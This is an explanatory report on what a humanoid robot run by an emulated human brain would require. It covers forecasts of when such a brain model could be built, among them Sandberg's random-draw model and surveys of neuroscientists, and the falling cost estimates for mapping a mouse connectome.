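# Humanoid robots run by simulated brains: timelines, costs and technical limits

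## What a robot run by a simulated brain would need

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan, with a torso, arms and usually legs. Engineers already build such robots. Neuroscientists build computer models of animal brains, and some hope to model the human brain. Nobody has built a humanoid robot that moves under the control of a working model of a human brain. How soon anyone could, and whether money or unsolved problems stand in the way, depends a good deal on how one defines such a robot.

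*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, outlines a robot made up of a brain model, a hardware body, and an interface that translates between them. Suppose the robot reaches for a cup. Its camera produces a grid of brightness values, which the interface converts into the signals an eye would send down the optic nerve. The brain model then computes its next moments of activity, including activity in the nerve cells that command muscles. The interface turns those commands into joint movements, because the robot has motors instead of muscles. When the fingers touch the cup, the interface converts readings from their pressure sensors into touch signals, and the loop starts again.

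Sandberg and Bostrom point out that the computer can be outside the robot's body. It must run the brain model in real time, which means computing one second of brain activity in one second. If the model ran ten times slower, the robot would close its fingers too late to catch a falling cup.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain model has to reproduce the work of neurons, the cells that carry signals through the nervous system. A neuron adds up its inputs and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold, which the Dana Foundation's *How does the brain work* puts at about −55 millivolts. The resulting brief electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels along the neuron's output fibre (the axon) to a synapse, the junction with the next cell. There the neuron releases chemicals that cross a tiny gap and make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire.

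BrainFacts' *How Neurons Communicate* explains that the senses convert stimuli into electrical signals, and that electrical signals in muscles make them contract. An interface between a simulated brain and a robot's body has to imitate both conversions. BrainFacts adds that activity strengthens or weakens synapses. Lasting changes of this kind, known as plasticity, are how a brain learns and remembers.

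Researchers are starting with smaller brains and working up to the human brain. The neuron counts in the table come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the web summary of a long report on the field. The last column is a rough calculation of synapses per neuron.

| Animal | Neurons | Increase over the row above | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | | about 20 |
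| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 470 times | about 360 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 500 times | about 3,000 |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1,200 times | 3,000 to 6,000 |

*Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the physician who led the report, describes a model with 600 synapses per neuron as five to ten times short of reality. That implies 3,000 to 6,000 synapses per neuron, or about 260 to 520 trillion in a human brain. At least up to the mouse, larger brains also have many more synapses per neuron, so neuron counts alone understate the increase in scale.

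The well-known figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than it looks. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains, which supports an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five female brains, using the same technique, gave 61 to 73 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters for planning a brain model, because the whole range spans less than a factor of two, while the human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as the mouse brain.

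### Simulation and emulation

People use "simulated brain" loosely to mean either a simulation or an emulation, and the difference is important. A simulation matches a system's outputs but may not reproduce the internal processes that cause them. An emulation matches the outputs by running the same causal processes, at some chosen level of detail.

Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference between simulation and emulation formally. A system has a state *x(t)* at time *t*. An update rule *f* takes the current state and the input *I* and gives the next state, *x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, and an output rule *g* turns the state into behaviour, *O(t) = g(x(t))*. A second system, with rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts in a closely matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if *F* and *f* are also the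 same rule, apart from how the states are labelled. No brain model could satisfy this definition strictly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow until the outputs no longer agree. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little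 information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, since many different inner workings could have produced the same pages.

Even specialists use the term "brain simulator" inconsistently. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, Schons calls language models brain simulators "in a sense". Schons's essay *Building Brains on a Computer* says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. Schons's view of how the models work is the same in both.

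Today's humanoid robots have no brain model of either kind. They run on robot policies, which are neural networks trained on examples and in virtual environments to turn sensor readings into movements. Despite their name, the neural networks used in machine learning have very little in common with brain tissue, as Schons notes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. A policy could make a robot walk exactly like a person without reproducing how a human brain produces walking.

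### What counts as an emulation

A brain simulation could model populations of neurons, single neurons, the chemistry inside each neuron, or individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom's approach assumes what they call scale separation, meaning that below some level, fine detail stops affecting behaviour. Similarly, one can predict what a computer program will do without tracking the currents in the chip. If the brain has no such level, whole brain emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, the experts mostly expected the right level to lie between networks of spiking neurons and models that include the concentrations of chemicals within cells. Nobody has settled the question since.

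Zanichelli and colleagues therefore set a floor. On the web summary's list, a minimal brain emulation must:

- cover approximately all the neurons of the brain;
- take its wiring from an accurate connectome, a map of all the neurons and the synapses that join them;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons, which treat each neuron as a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, ignoring its shape;
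- run on the timescale of spikes.

The team's own documents differ on how many neurons make a "whole" brain. The threshold is 90% of neurons in the report, but 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume in the web summary. More important, the five conditions are only a minimum, and a model could meet them all and still predict the brain's behaviour badly.

The list also leaves out plasticity, a serious omission for a robot. People tune their motor skills to the length and weight of their own limbs, so those skills may no longer fit when a brain model controls a robot body. Zanichelli and colleagues also present the opposing view that a rough substitute for the body might be enough, since people who lose limbs or hear through cochlear implants keep their memories and identity. But that argument depends on the emulation being able to adapt.

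Sandberg and Bostrom note that the spinal cord helps control standing and stepping, and that its neurons learn. A model of the brain alone would lack whatever the cord had learned. Adding the cord would take almost no extra computing power, since it has only about 13.5 million neurons. A generic cord might work, but the brain model would have to adapt to it, perhaps over months of simulated time, and the body would be close to paralysed until then. A brain model with fixed synapses might never learn to stand up, even if it had passed the minimal test.

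Schons's guide sets a higher standard, "biologically faithful" emulation, which adds the full growth and pruning of connections, neurons modelled in several compartments, cells other than neurons, interacting chemical signalling systems, and a virtual body. Simple virtual bodies already exist for models of the worm, the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a species-generic emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn, from an individual emulation, which keeps most of one person's memories and skills. A robot needs only the generic kind. Copying a particular person is a further and more speculative step. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains to get enough of it.

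### Three tasks

To build the brain model, researchers have to record activity in living brains, map the wiring, and write a model that combines the recordings with the wiring map.

Researchers record neurons by inserting electrodes that pick up spikes directly, or by engineering neurons to glow when active and filming them through a microscope. Mapping is done on dead tissue. Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software then follows every neuron from slice to slice. An axon one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images, and a single error can cut a neuron in two or fuse it with its neighbour, so people proofread the results and correct the software's mistakes. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve the synapses.

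The model is a large set of equations, one or more for each neuron. In a simple version, a neuron's voltage rises with its inputs, leaks away over time, and resets after each spike. The equations contain adjustable numbers, such as how quickly a neuron recovers or how strongly a synapse acts. The wiring map shows which neurons to connect but does not determine most of these numbers, so researchers adjust them until the model's activity matches the recordings.

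### Money and method

A bottleneck here is the factor whose easing would most bring forward the date of such a robot. A step is cost-limited if people know how to do it and more money would get it done. It is science-limited if nobody has a method, so money buys only attempts. Sandberg and Bostrom made much the same distinction in 2008, writing that extra funding can fairly easily scale up scanning or computing but helps less with gaps in the understanding of the brain.

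The distinction is useful, but a step can move from one side of it to the other. Schons reports, for example, that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping the wiring of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Those figures make cost look like the obstacle, because proofreaders knew how to do the work but there was a vast amount of it.

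In 2025 Google researchers released PATHFINDER, an AI system that raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. If the whole gain carried over, the Wellcome Trust's estimate for proofreading would fall to roughly $83 million to $250 million. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that the gain still needs validating on other kinds of data. Taking into account expansion microscopy and molecular labels for individual neurons as well, Schons now estimates about $100 million and five years for the entire map, but later in the same essay puts a first mouse map in the "low hundreds of millions". These estimates come from people with a stake in the field. Schons's company coordinated the 2025 report and administered its funds, and one co-author, Philip Shiu, holds equity in Eon Systems, a brain-emulation company. Even the higher figure is a small fraction of the 2023 estimate, and the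 drop came from changes in method rather than more funding.

Money did help to produce the method, however. PATHFINDER learned what real neurons look like from thousands of reconstructions that people had been paid to check by hand. Cost had limited how much of this checking could be done, and PATHFINDER made it cheap.

Spending can also help with steps that have no method yet. The clearest example is working out how a neuron behaves from its structure alone, which large brains will require because nobody can record all their neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved challenge. They also cite a 2021 experiment in which Holler and colleagues measured synapses in slices of mouse cortex, examined the same synapses under an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. Schons thinks that a series of larger studies, probably costing tens of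 millions of dollars, could show what data a mammal-sized model needs. If they succeed, researchers could solve part of the problem by paying for measurements. Schons also raises the possibility that a faithful model needs hundreds of molecular labels per neuron. If the studies show that it does, the remaining work will cost more.

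## Forecasts of when it could be built

Forecasters usually give dates for the brain model but not the body, so a date for the whole robot has to be estimated from its parts. Forecasts for a human brain model range from 2019 to well past 2125. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how hard the science is, but much of it comes from forecasters using the same name for different things.

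In 2009 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project, a brain-modelling effort at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, said of building a human brain that "we can do it in 10 years". Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* quoted the claim in 2010. The ten years ended in 2019, and nobody has built one yet.

Two later studies were more careful. Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) asked whether emulation was plausible by 2063 and sketched four scenarios in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, written in 2013. Sandberg (2014) estimated a date by running the same calculation 100,000 times with random inputs in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*.

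The other forecasts date from 2024 or later. For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. By late October 2025, 173 people had answered *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. Dobromir Rahnev, a psychologist who studies perception, gave a personal view in Georgia Tech's *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* (2025). The newest is the Allen Institute article of May 2026.

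| Forecast | Method | Date for a human brain | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markram, 2009, quoted in Scientific American | Project leader's promise | About 2019 | Building "a human brain" |
| Eth and colleagues, 2013 | Scenarios | By 2063, in the scenario they thought likeliest | Thoughts, feelings, memories and skills intact |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Random-draw model | Median 2064, if it ever happens | One-to-one model of the whole brain's function, in real time |
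| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 | Survey of neuroscientists | Median 2125 (10% by 2075, 90% by 2200) | Behaviour indistinguishable from the original brain's |
| Rahnev, 2025, for Georgia Tech | Personal judgement | Not within 100 years, perhaps within 200 | An uploaded person who keeps memories and a sense of self |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Pooled predictions | November 2073 (range January 2042 to 2207) | A human brain emulated "in full" |
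| Allen Institute, May 2026 | Scientists' expectations | "A few decades away" | A model that behaves as it does for the same reasons as a brain |

### What the forecasters had in mind

A robot needs only a generic brain model, so several forecasters were aiming at something harder than it requires.

Rahnev's article is about mind uploading, in which a person lives on inside a computer, so a brain model that controlled a robot well but did not reproduce a particular person would not count. Some of the obstacles Rahnev raises also apply to the robot, such as the constant adjustments in every neuron and the open question of how detailed the model must be. Rahnev expects billionaires to pay gladly for a chance to live forever, and so does not see money as an obstacle.

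Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues told the neuroscientists they surveyed that an emulation would respond indistinguishably from the particular brain it was based on. The survey also asked whether an animal's long-term memories could in theory be reproduced from its preserved brain plus recordings from other members of its species. The median probability given was 40%, rising to 62% if researchers had recorded from that same animal before preserving it. A robot would not need a particular brain's memories, so the survey's dates for emulation may be somewhat late for this purpose.

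The survey's forecasts are also coarse, because respondents picked the nearest year from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. A median of 2125 could therefore mean any year from about 2110 to 2137. The final choices were 2200 and "Never". Only 10.3% of respondents put the chance of ever emulating a human brain below 10%.

The respondents' dates for smaller animals are better evidence of what they think the obstacle is. Their median was 2045 for the worm and 2065 for the mouse. The worm has about 300 neurons and researchers have already mapped its wiring, so the price of scanning or computing can't explain a wait of twenty years. The respondents presumably doubted that anyone could soon turn the map into a faithful model, although limited funding for worm research might explain part of the delay.

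The gaps between the animals are also odd, because the median respondent expected the step from worm to mouse, which multiplies the neurons by more than 200,000, to take 20 years, and the step from mouse to human, which multiplies them by only about 1,200, to take 60. *A future timeline*, by the theoretical neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith, assumes that computing capacity doubles every eighteen months. At that rate, growth in computing alone would provide a 1,200-fold increase in a little over fifteen years. Eliasmith's timeline is unusual in counting only neurons that run in real time within an interactive, real-world environment, which is close to what a robot needs.

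An Allen Institute article gives much earlier dates for small animals. It says scientists could emulate the whole brain of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish in three to eight years, between 2029 and 2034. If both this forecast and the survey's were right, the fly would be emulated more than a decade before the worm, even though the fly has a few hundred times as many neurons. The two groups almost certainly define success differently. The article summarises the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, and a model could meet that report's minimal standard and still fail the survey's test of behaviour.

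The Allen Institute also has a stake in the answer, since its work is mapping and modeling brains and one of its scientists, Anton Arkhipov, co-wrote the report. Schons likewise expects a human brain emulation within the next few decades.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, who ran the survey, also have a stake in its results. They declare that two of the three work for organisations that preserve brains or bodies, and that CryoDAO, a research association with one of them on its board, paid for the study. They would presumably welcome early dates, yet their survey produced the latest median in the table. A bigger worry is that the people who replied may not be representative, since the 312 responses came from about 4,100 working email addresses, a rate of under 8%. However, the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it probably did not attract enthusiasts for emulation.

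Eth and colleagues called one of four scenarios the most likely but did not give a probability, and its chance could be well under half. They were least sure whether anyone would develop tiny probes that gather data inside a living brain, and whether the people pursuing emulation would cooperate or compete.

The main Metaculus question is only about when someone will emulate the human brain "in full". A companion question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, requires an emulated human who is functioning, lasting and sane, which suits a robot quite well. Forecasters there gave emulation a 1% chance of arriving before other human-level AI. The forecast date for full emulation moves a little from month to month. It was March 2073 in September 2025 and November 2073 in October, with the same number of forecasters, but this shift is insignificant given the range of 2042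 to 2207.

A smaller group of 41 forecasters on Metaculus estimated that running the first emulation for one hour of its own experience would cost about $7,620, with a range from $138 to $381,000. Because a robot must run in real time, an eight-hour day would cost roughly $61,000.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts when a computer system capable of subjective experience would exist, and the median answer gave a 50% chance by 2050. This is not a forecast of brain emulation alone, because it also covers trained AI systems, which the experts thought were likelier to come first.

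### Sandberg's model

Sandberg is the only one of these forecasters to set out a calculation that others can check and change. It also addresses directly what would hold emulation back. The model assumes that emulation arrives once four conditions hold:

- there is enough computing power to run a brain at the necessary level of detail;
- some project has the budget to buy that computing power;
- a scanner can capture at least one whole human brain at that level of detail;
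- neuroscientists understand enough to turn the scan into a running model.

Nobody knows when any of these will hold, so the program draws them at random. It first picks the level of detail from a bell curve centred on detailed models of the electrical behaviour of neurons. A finer level has more parts to simulate and needs more arithmetic for each part, and together these determine the computing power required, *C*. It then picks a budget, *B*, between $1 million and $1 billion, evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a budget of $1–10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.

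The price of computing is harder to forecast. Sandberg's program repeatedly draws random samples from historical data on computer performance and fits an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to each one. Each sample gives a slightly different curve, *M(t)*, for the computing power that one dollar buys in year *t*. The hardware is ready in the first year in which *M(t)* multiplied by the budget, *B*, reaches *C*, the computing power needed to run one brain in real time. Sandberg notes that a slower emulation could be possible earlier, though it would be little use for a robot.

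Sandberg's model starts scanning and neuroscience on the same random date within thirty years of 2014. Scanning then takes about ten years, give or take ten, because Sandberg considers it an engineering job comparable to sequencing the human genome. The time needed for neuroscience varies much more, with a standard deviation of thirty years. Sandberg calls it the hardest part to estimate because success depends partly on luck and on whether the chosen methods suit the brain.

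The last condition to arrive sets the date:

*T(emulation) = max( T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience) )*

In a made-up example, one run draws a research start in 2030, twelve years for scanning, twenty-five years for neuroscience, and affordable computing in 2061. Scanning is ready in 2042 and neuroscience in 2055, so the run's date is 2061, when the last condition is met. Shortening scanning to two years would not change that date, because only meeting the last condition sooner would bring it forward.

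Half of the successful runs reached emulation before 2064, a quarter before 2053 and three quarters before 2080. Only 2.4% did so before 2040.

These figures exclude the 20% of runs in which computing power levelled off too low for emulation ever to be achieved. If those runs are included, the chance of emulation by 2064 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% around 2070. Later writers tend not to mention the exclusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, gives about a 50% probability of emulation by 2064 without this condition, and credits the estimate to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap instead of the 2014 model.

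Sandberg also ran the model with older computing data, published by the economist William Nordhaus in 2001, and with a simple exponential curve that never levels off.

| Computing assumption | Runs that never succeed | Median of the rest | Middle half | Last to arrive, in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, main data | 20% | 2064 | 2053–2080 | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
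| S-shaped curve, Nordhaus data | 51% | 2059 | 2047–2074 | Hardware 32%, neuroscience 51%, scanning 17% |
| Exponential curve | None, in principle | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Mostly hardware |

With the same assumptions about the brain, the median date moves by more than fifty years depending on the computing curve. The exponential curve gives the latest dates, even though it has no ceiling, because it follows the slow long-run trend, while the S-shaped curves reflect the faster growth after 2000.

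Hardware is the main obstacle with both the main data and the Nordhaus data when runs that fail for want of hardware are counted as hardware-limited, which they are. It is the obstacle in about 65% of all runs with the main data and about 67% with the Nordhaus data, while neuroscience is the last obstacle to be overcome in 28% and 25%. Neuroscience seems to overtake hardware with the Nordhaus data mostly because the reported percentages leave out failed runs. Those percentages can only describe successful runs, because 51% of all runs fail for want of hardware, yet hardware's reported share is 32%.

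In the model, computing appears to be the most likely bottleneck, and more money could ease it. The largest budget in the model is a thousand times the smallest and, at Eliasmith's rate of growth, buys computing power that the smallest could buy only fifteen years later. Some runs that now fail would also succeed if the project could spend more than $1 billion. A bigger computing budget makes no difference in runs where neuroscience or scanning comes last, and the model does not include spending on either.

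A major limitation of Sandberg's model is that it allows for hardware never becoming adequate but assumes that neuroscience will eventually succeed. Sandberg assumes that the problem of interpreting a brain scan can be solved, and calls this optimistic. If brains are not computable, or if scans miss something essential, emulation will never arrive, and Sandberg saw no way to estimate the probability of that. Because only hardware can fail permanently in the model, its results will tend to make hardware look like the main obstacle.

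The hardware forecast also has weaknesses. Sandberg's 90% interval for the computing power a dollar will buy in 2100 runs from about 10⁹ to 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second, or 37 orders of magnitude. At the top of that range, a dollar buys far more computing than the limit Sandberg cites for a kilogram of matter that uses single atoms as bits. Sandberg also left out the cost of electricity, although in some runs of the model one brain needs more power than the whole world generates. Sandberg advises taking the predictions "with a great deal of salt" and describes the inputs as personal guesses.

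Even so, the distinction between hardware and neuroscience is useful in practice, because the two cases would look different from outside. If hardware is the last obstacle, working emulations of small animals will appear well before the first human one, which will need between $1 million and $1 billion of computing. One robot would be about all anyone could afford. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, the field may appear stuck for decades and then succeed suddenly, when computing is already cheap. One brain model could then run in thousands of robots almost at once.

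### Missing prerequisites

Leaving out a condition can only make a forecast too early, because the last condition to be met sets the date. Alstott's main criticism of brain emulation forecasts, in *Will We Hit a Wall?* (2014, finished in 2013), is that most consider only a fraction of the network of technologies that emulation depends on. The rest may include a slowly developing bottleneck, which need not be obvious.

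If brain emulation needed ten separate technologies, each with an independent 90% chance of being ready by some year, there would be only a 35% chance that all ten were ready by then. A forecaster who considered only three of them would estimate 73%.

Alstott's more hopeful claim is that forecasters can spot a bottleneck even when their individual forecasts are noisy. If a project needs ten technologies, and experts expect nine around 2040 and the tenth around 2070, the tenth will still usually come last even though each guess could easily be ten years off. Researchers who know this can start on the tenth early, when their work will bring forward the date the whole project is finished.

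System identification, the task of working out the rules of an unknown component from its inputs and outputs, is a neglected prerequisite for brain emulation. In the interview *Randal Koene on whole brain emulation* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2014), Koene, a neuroscientist who works on brain emulation, said that the Oxford workshop report that became the 2008 roadmap dealt almost entirely with capturing the brain's structure and did not explicitly address system identification.

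Sandberg's model has similar gaps for robots. Its neuroscience condition is broad enough to cover system identification, but the model leaves out the interface that turns camera images into nerve signals, the months that a brain model may need to adapt to a new body, and the body itself. Eth and colleagues did include simulating a body and an environment among their four essential technologies, along with scanning, translating the scan and running the model.

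### Putting the brain and the body together

A forecast of when the robot could be built requires the probability that a suitable brain model and a suitable body will both exist by a given year. The separate probabilities for the brain model and the body limit this joint probability but do not determine it. It cannot be higher than the smaller of the two, or lower than their sum minus one (or zero, if that is negative). If the two events are independent, it is the product of the two probabilities.

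In Sandberg's median forecast, the brain model has a 50% chance of being built by 2064. If the body has an 80% chance by then, a figure assumed here only to show the method, the robot's chance is between 30% and 50%, and it is 40% if the brain model and the body are independent.

| Forecast for the brain model | Brain | Body (assumed) | Robot, at least | Robot, if independent | Robot, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
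| Sandberg, by 2064, successful runs only | 50% | 80% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Sandberg, by 2064, counting failed runs | 40% | 80% | 20% | 32% | 40% |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, by 2075 | 10% | 80% | 0% | 8% | 10% |

The two parts are probably not independent. Cheap computing helps engineers both to run brain models and to train robots, and a war or a ban on the technology could stop both. Some of Caviola and Saad's experts gave regulation and catastrophe as reasons for their dates. Shared causes raise the chance of getting both parts above the product of their separate chances and towards the lower of the two, so on Sandberg's median the chance of such a robot by 2064 would be between 40% and 50%.

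The median date for having both the brain model and the body is generally later than the median date for either one alone. If each had an independent 50% chance of existing by 2064, the chance of having both by then would be only 25%, so the median date for the robot would be later than 2064.

A brain model and a body could both exist and still not work together, so the calculation needs a third probability. If the chance of connecting them successfully by 2064, given that both exist, were 70%, the 40% in the first row would drop to 28%.

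Forecasts of robot sales are a poor basis for estimating the probability that a suitable body will exist. The estimate concerns whether there will be at least one body, at any price, that a brain model could learn to use. A company could sell many humanoid robots that run on trained policies and carry boxes with simple grippers, without any of them having the dense sense of touch or the fine control that a human brain model would rely on. Manufacturers also have an obvious reason to name early dates.

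The robot's chance does not depend much on the exact figure for the body. If the brain model follows Sandberg's median forecast and the two chances are independent, raising the body's chance from 80% to 95% raises the robot's from 40% to 47.5%. Raising the brain model's chance by 15 points instead raises the robot's to 52%. On the neuroscientists' dates the body hardly matters, because the robot's chance by 2075 would be 10% even if a body were certain by then.

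## The view that money is the main limit

When the robot could be built depends mostly on when the brain model is ready. Schons and the 2025 report make the fullest case that more money would produce the model sooner, and their argument begins with data. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the main barrier to better models is a shortage of good experimental data, and that hardware and algorithms limit the field less. Nobody has yet recorded a whole brain at single-cell resolution in any animal.

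Schons argues from history that computing power was never the real obstacle to simulating small brains. A computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, over six times as many as the worm C. elegans has, and researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986. Yet there is still no good model of the worm, because researchers don't have enough measurements of how neurons behave to set the adjustable numbers in the equations.

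The worm is an awkward example for this view. The best recordings cover about half of its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it crawls, because no current algorithm can follow its twisting body. That looks like a problem of method rather than money, since worms are cheap to study. But Zanichelli and colleagues list an end-to-end worm project among those that would need $10 million or more, so they apparently think a budget of that size could solve it.

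In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 counting related work in neuroscience, hardware and software. They put global funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years, spread across many small academic grants. That figure looks too small to cover all basic neuroscience, so they probably used a narrow definition. They conclude that a single funder could make an outsized difference.

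They also want to spend the money differently. University labs are good at finding methods but poorly suited to running a production line for years, so the report recommends specialised startups and focused research organisations, which are non-profits set up to finish one large engineering job.

One recent project gives an idea of what such a production line would have to do. Researchers at Harvard, Google and Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, recorded 70,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish while it performed tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons considers such matched data essential because it shows both how the neurons are connected and what they did. The researchers made hundreds of attempts before one worked, and the datasets have cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons expects later datasets to be much cheaper.

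### Schons's budgets and dates

Schons proposes starting with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or larval zebrafish. About $100 million would pay for recording and scanning several whole brains, with molecular labels added. Researchers could then vary the data they give a model and measure which kinds improve it, instead of relying on expert opinion. The mouse and the human would follow.

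| Target | Budget | Date | With Schons's error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval zebrafish | About $100 million | 2029–2034 | None given |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | $10 billion, 2040s |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Hundreds of billions, late 2060s to late 2090s |

Schons calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and the error bars extend only towards higher costs and later dates. The bars include Sandberg's median of 2064, but even their latest date is earlier than 2125, the date neuroscientists gave in the survey. In their web summary, Zanichelli and colleagues are a little less optimistic about the first step, which they estimate would cost in the "low $100Ms".

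The dates for the mouse and the human also assume that the small-animal model works, which limits how much time money can save. A funder with $50 billion could in principle pay for all three stages at once, but the small-animal stage is meant to show what data the other two need. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that skipped ahead to the mouse might find too late that it had left out a molecular label the model required.

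Schons is sceptical that AI will shorten the schedule much, because the work involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of them limited by the speed of chemical processes such as the swelling of a gel. Extra microscopes can scan more tissue at once, but they don't speed up those processes.

### Making a connectome

The wiring map has the best cost figures of any part of this programme. For electron microscopy, technicians either cut the preserved brain into sections tens of nanometres thick or repeatedly scan the surface of a block and shave off a thin layer.

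The second method produced a map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which Innovate UK announced in 2026 in *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Researchers cut the tissue, about the size of a poppy seed, into 66 pieces and imaged them for a year with seven electron microscopes. The map has 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections.

Expansion microscopy replaces the electron microscope with a cheaper light microscope. Light cannot separate features closer together than about 200 nanometres, and many parts of a neuron are 10 or 20 times smaller than that. If the tissue is embedded in a gel that swells it 20-fold in each direction, two points 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart, which a light microscope can resolve. The swelling also multiplies the volume by 8,000, so a human brain of about 1.2 litres would become nearly 10 cubic metres of gel.

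Proofreaders then correct the splits and merges left by the tracing software. Schons says this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches.

The fly figure agrees with the published projects. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* put the proofreading of the 2024 map at 33 person-years, or about 28 minutes for each of its 140,000 neurons at 2,000 hours a year. According to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, the male fly map took 29 proofreaders about 44 person-years, or 32 minutes a neuron. The second map took no less labour than the first, but it included the nerve cord, and the two teams may have proofread to different standards.

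The mouse estimates differ. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, the 2023 study behind the estimate of $7–21 billion for proofreading a mouse brain, put the labour at about 100,000 person-years. That is less than three hours for each of 70 million neurons, far below Schons's 40 hours. Schons also puts rodent proofreading at about $1,000 a neuron, which would make $70 billion for the whole mouse brain. Some of the difference may come from how thorough the proofreading is.

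Nobody has settled how much correction a brain map needs. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) found in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* that simple measures of the whole network stabilize predictably as people correct errors, so a team could estimate when more proofreading would no longer change its results much. They still call proofreading the dominant cost.

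*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) breaks the Wellcome estimate down by step and proposes savings for each. Payne works at E11 Bio, a focused research organisation that develops some of the cheaper methods and was looking for partners, so the savings on imaging and tracing are targets set by a developer of such methods. The proofreading row uses the 84-fold gain that Google reported for PATHFINDER.

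| Step, for one mouse brain | Wellcome estimate, 2023 | Proposed saving | Cost if the saving is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | Light microscopes, 10 times cheaper | $20–30 million |
| Aligning and tracing | $800 million | Leaner software, 10 to 100 times cheaper | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | PATHFINDER, 84 times faster | $83–250 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | | $110–360 million |

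Proofreading accounts for about 87% of the cost at the bottom of the range and more than 95%, the share Payne gave, only at the top. Even if proofreading were free, the other two steps would still cost about $1 billion. Schons's figure of $100 million for a mouse map therefore requires savings on all three steps, with a larger saving on proofreading than PATHFINDER alone provides.

It may also not be possible to combine the savings in full, because Google measured PATHFINDER's gain on electron microscope images, while the saving on imaging comes from switching to light microscopes. Using PATHFINDER with electron microscopes would bring the total to roughly $290–630 million, provided the software savings still applied.

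Payne says that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so the software has to compress them as the microscope produces them.

### Replacing the proofreaders

PATHFINDER joins fragments of neurons only where the result has a plausible shape. Google Research has since trained it on artificial neuron shapes as well as real ones, which cut reconstruction errors by 4.4%. Google calculates that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If labour falls in proportion to errors, proofreading a mouse brain with PATHFINDER would take about 3,600 person-years, 28 times less than Wellcome's estimate of 100,000. Google's figure for the gain is 84-fold, possibly because it started from a higher estimate. At the labour price that Wellcome's figures imply, the proofreading would then cost between $250 million and $750 million.

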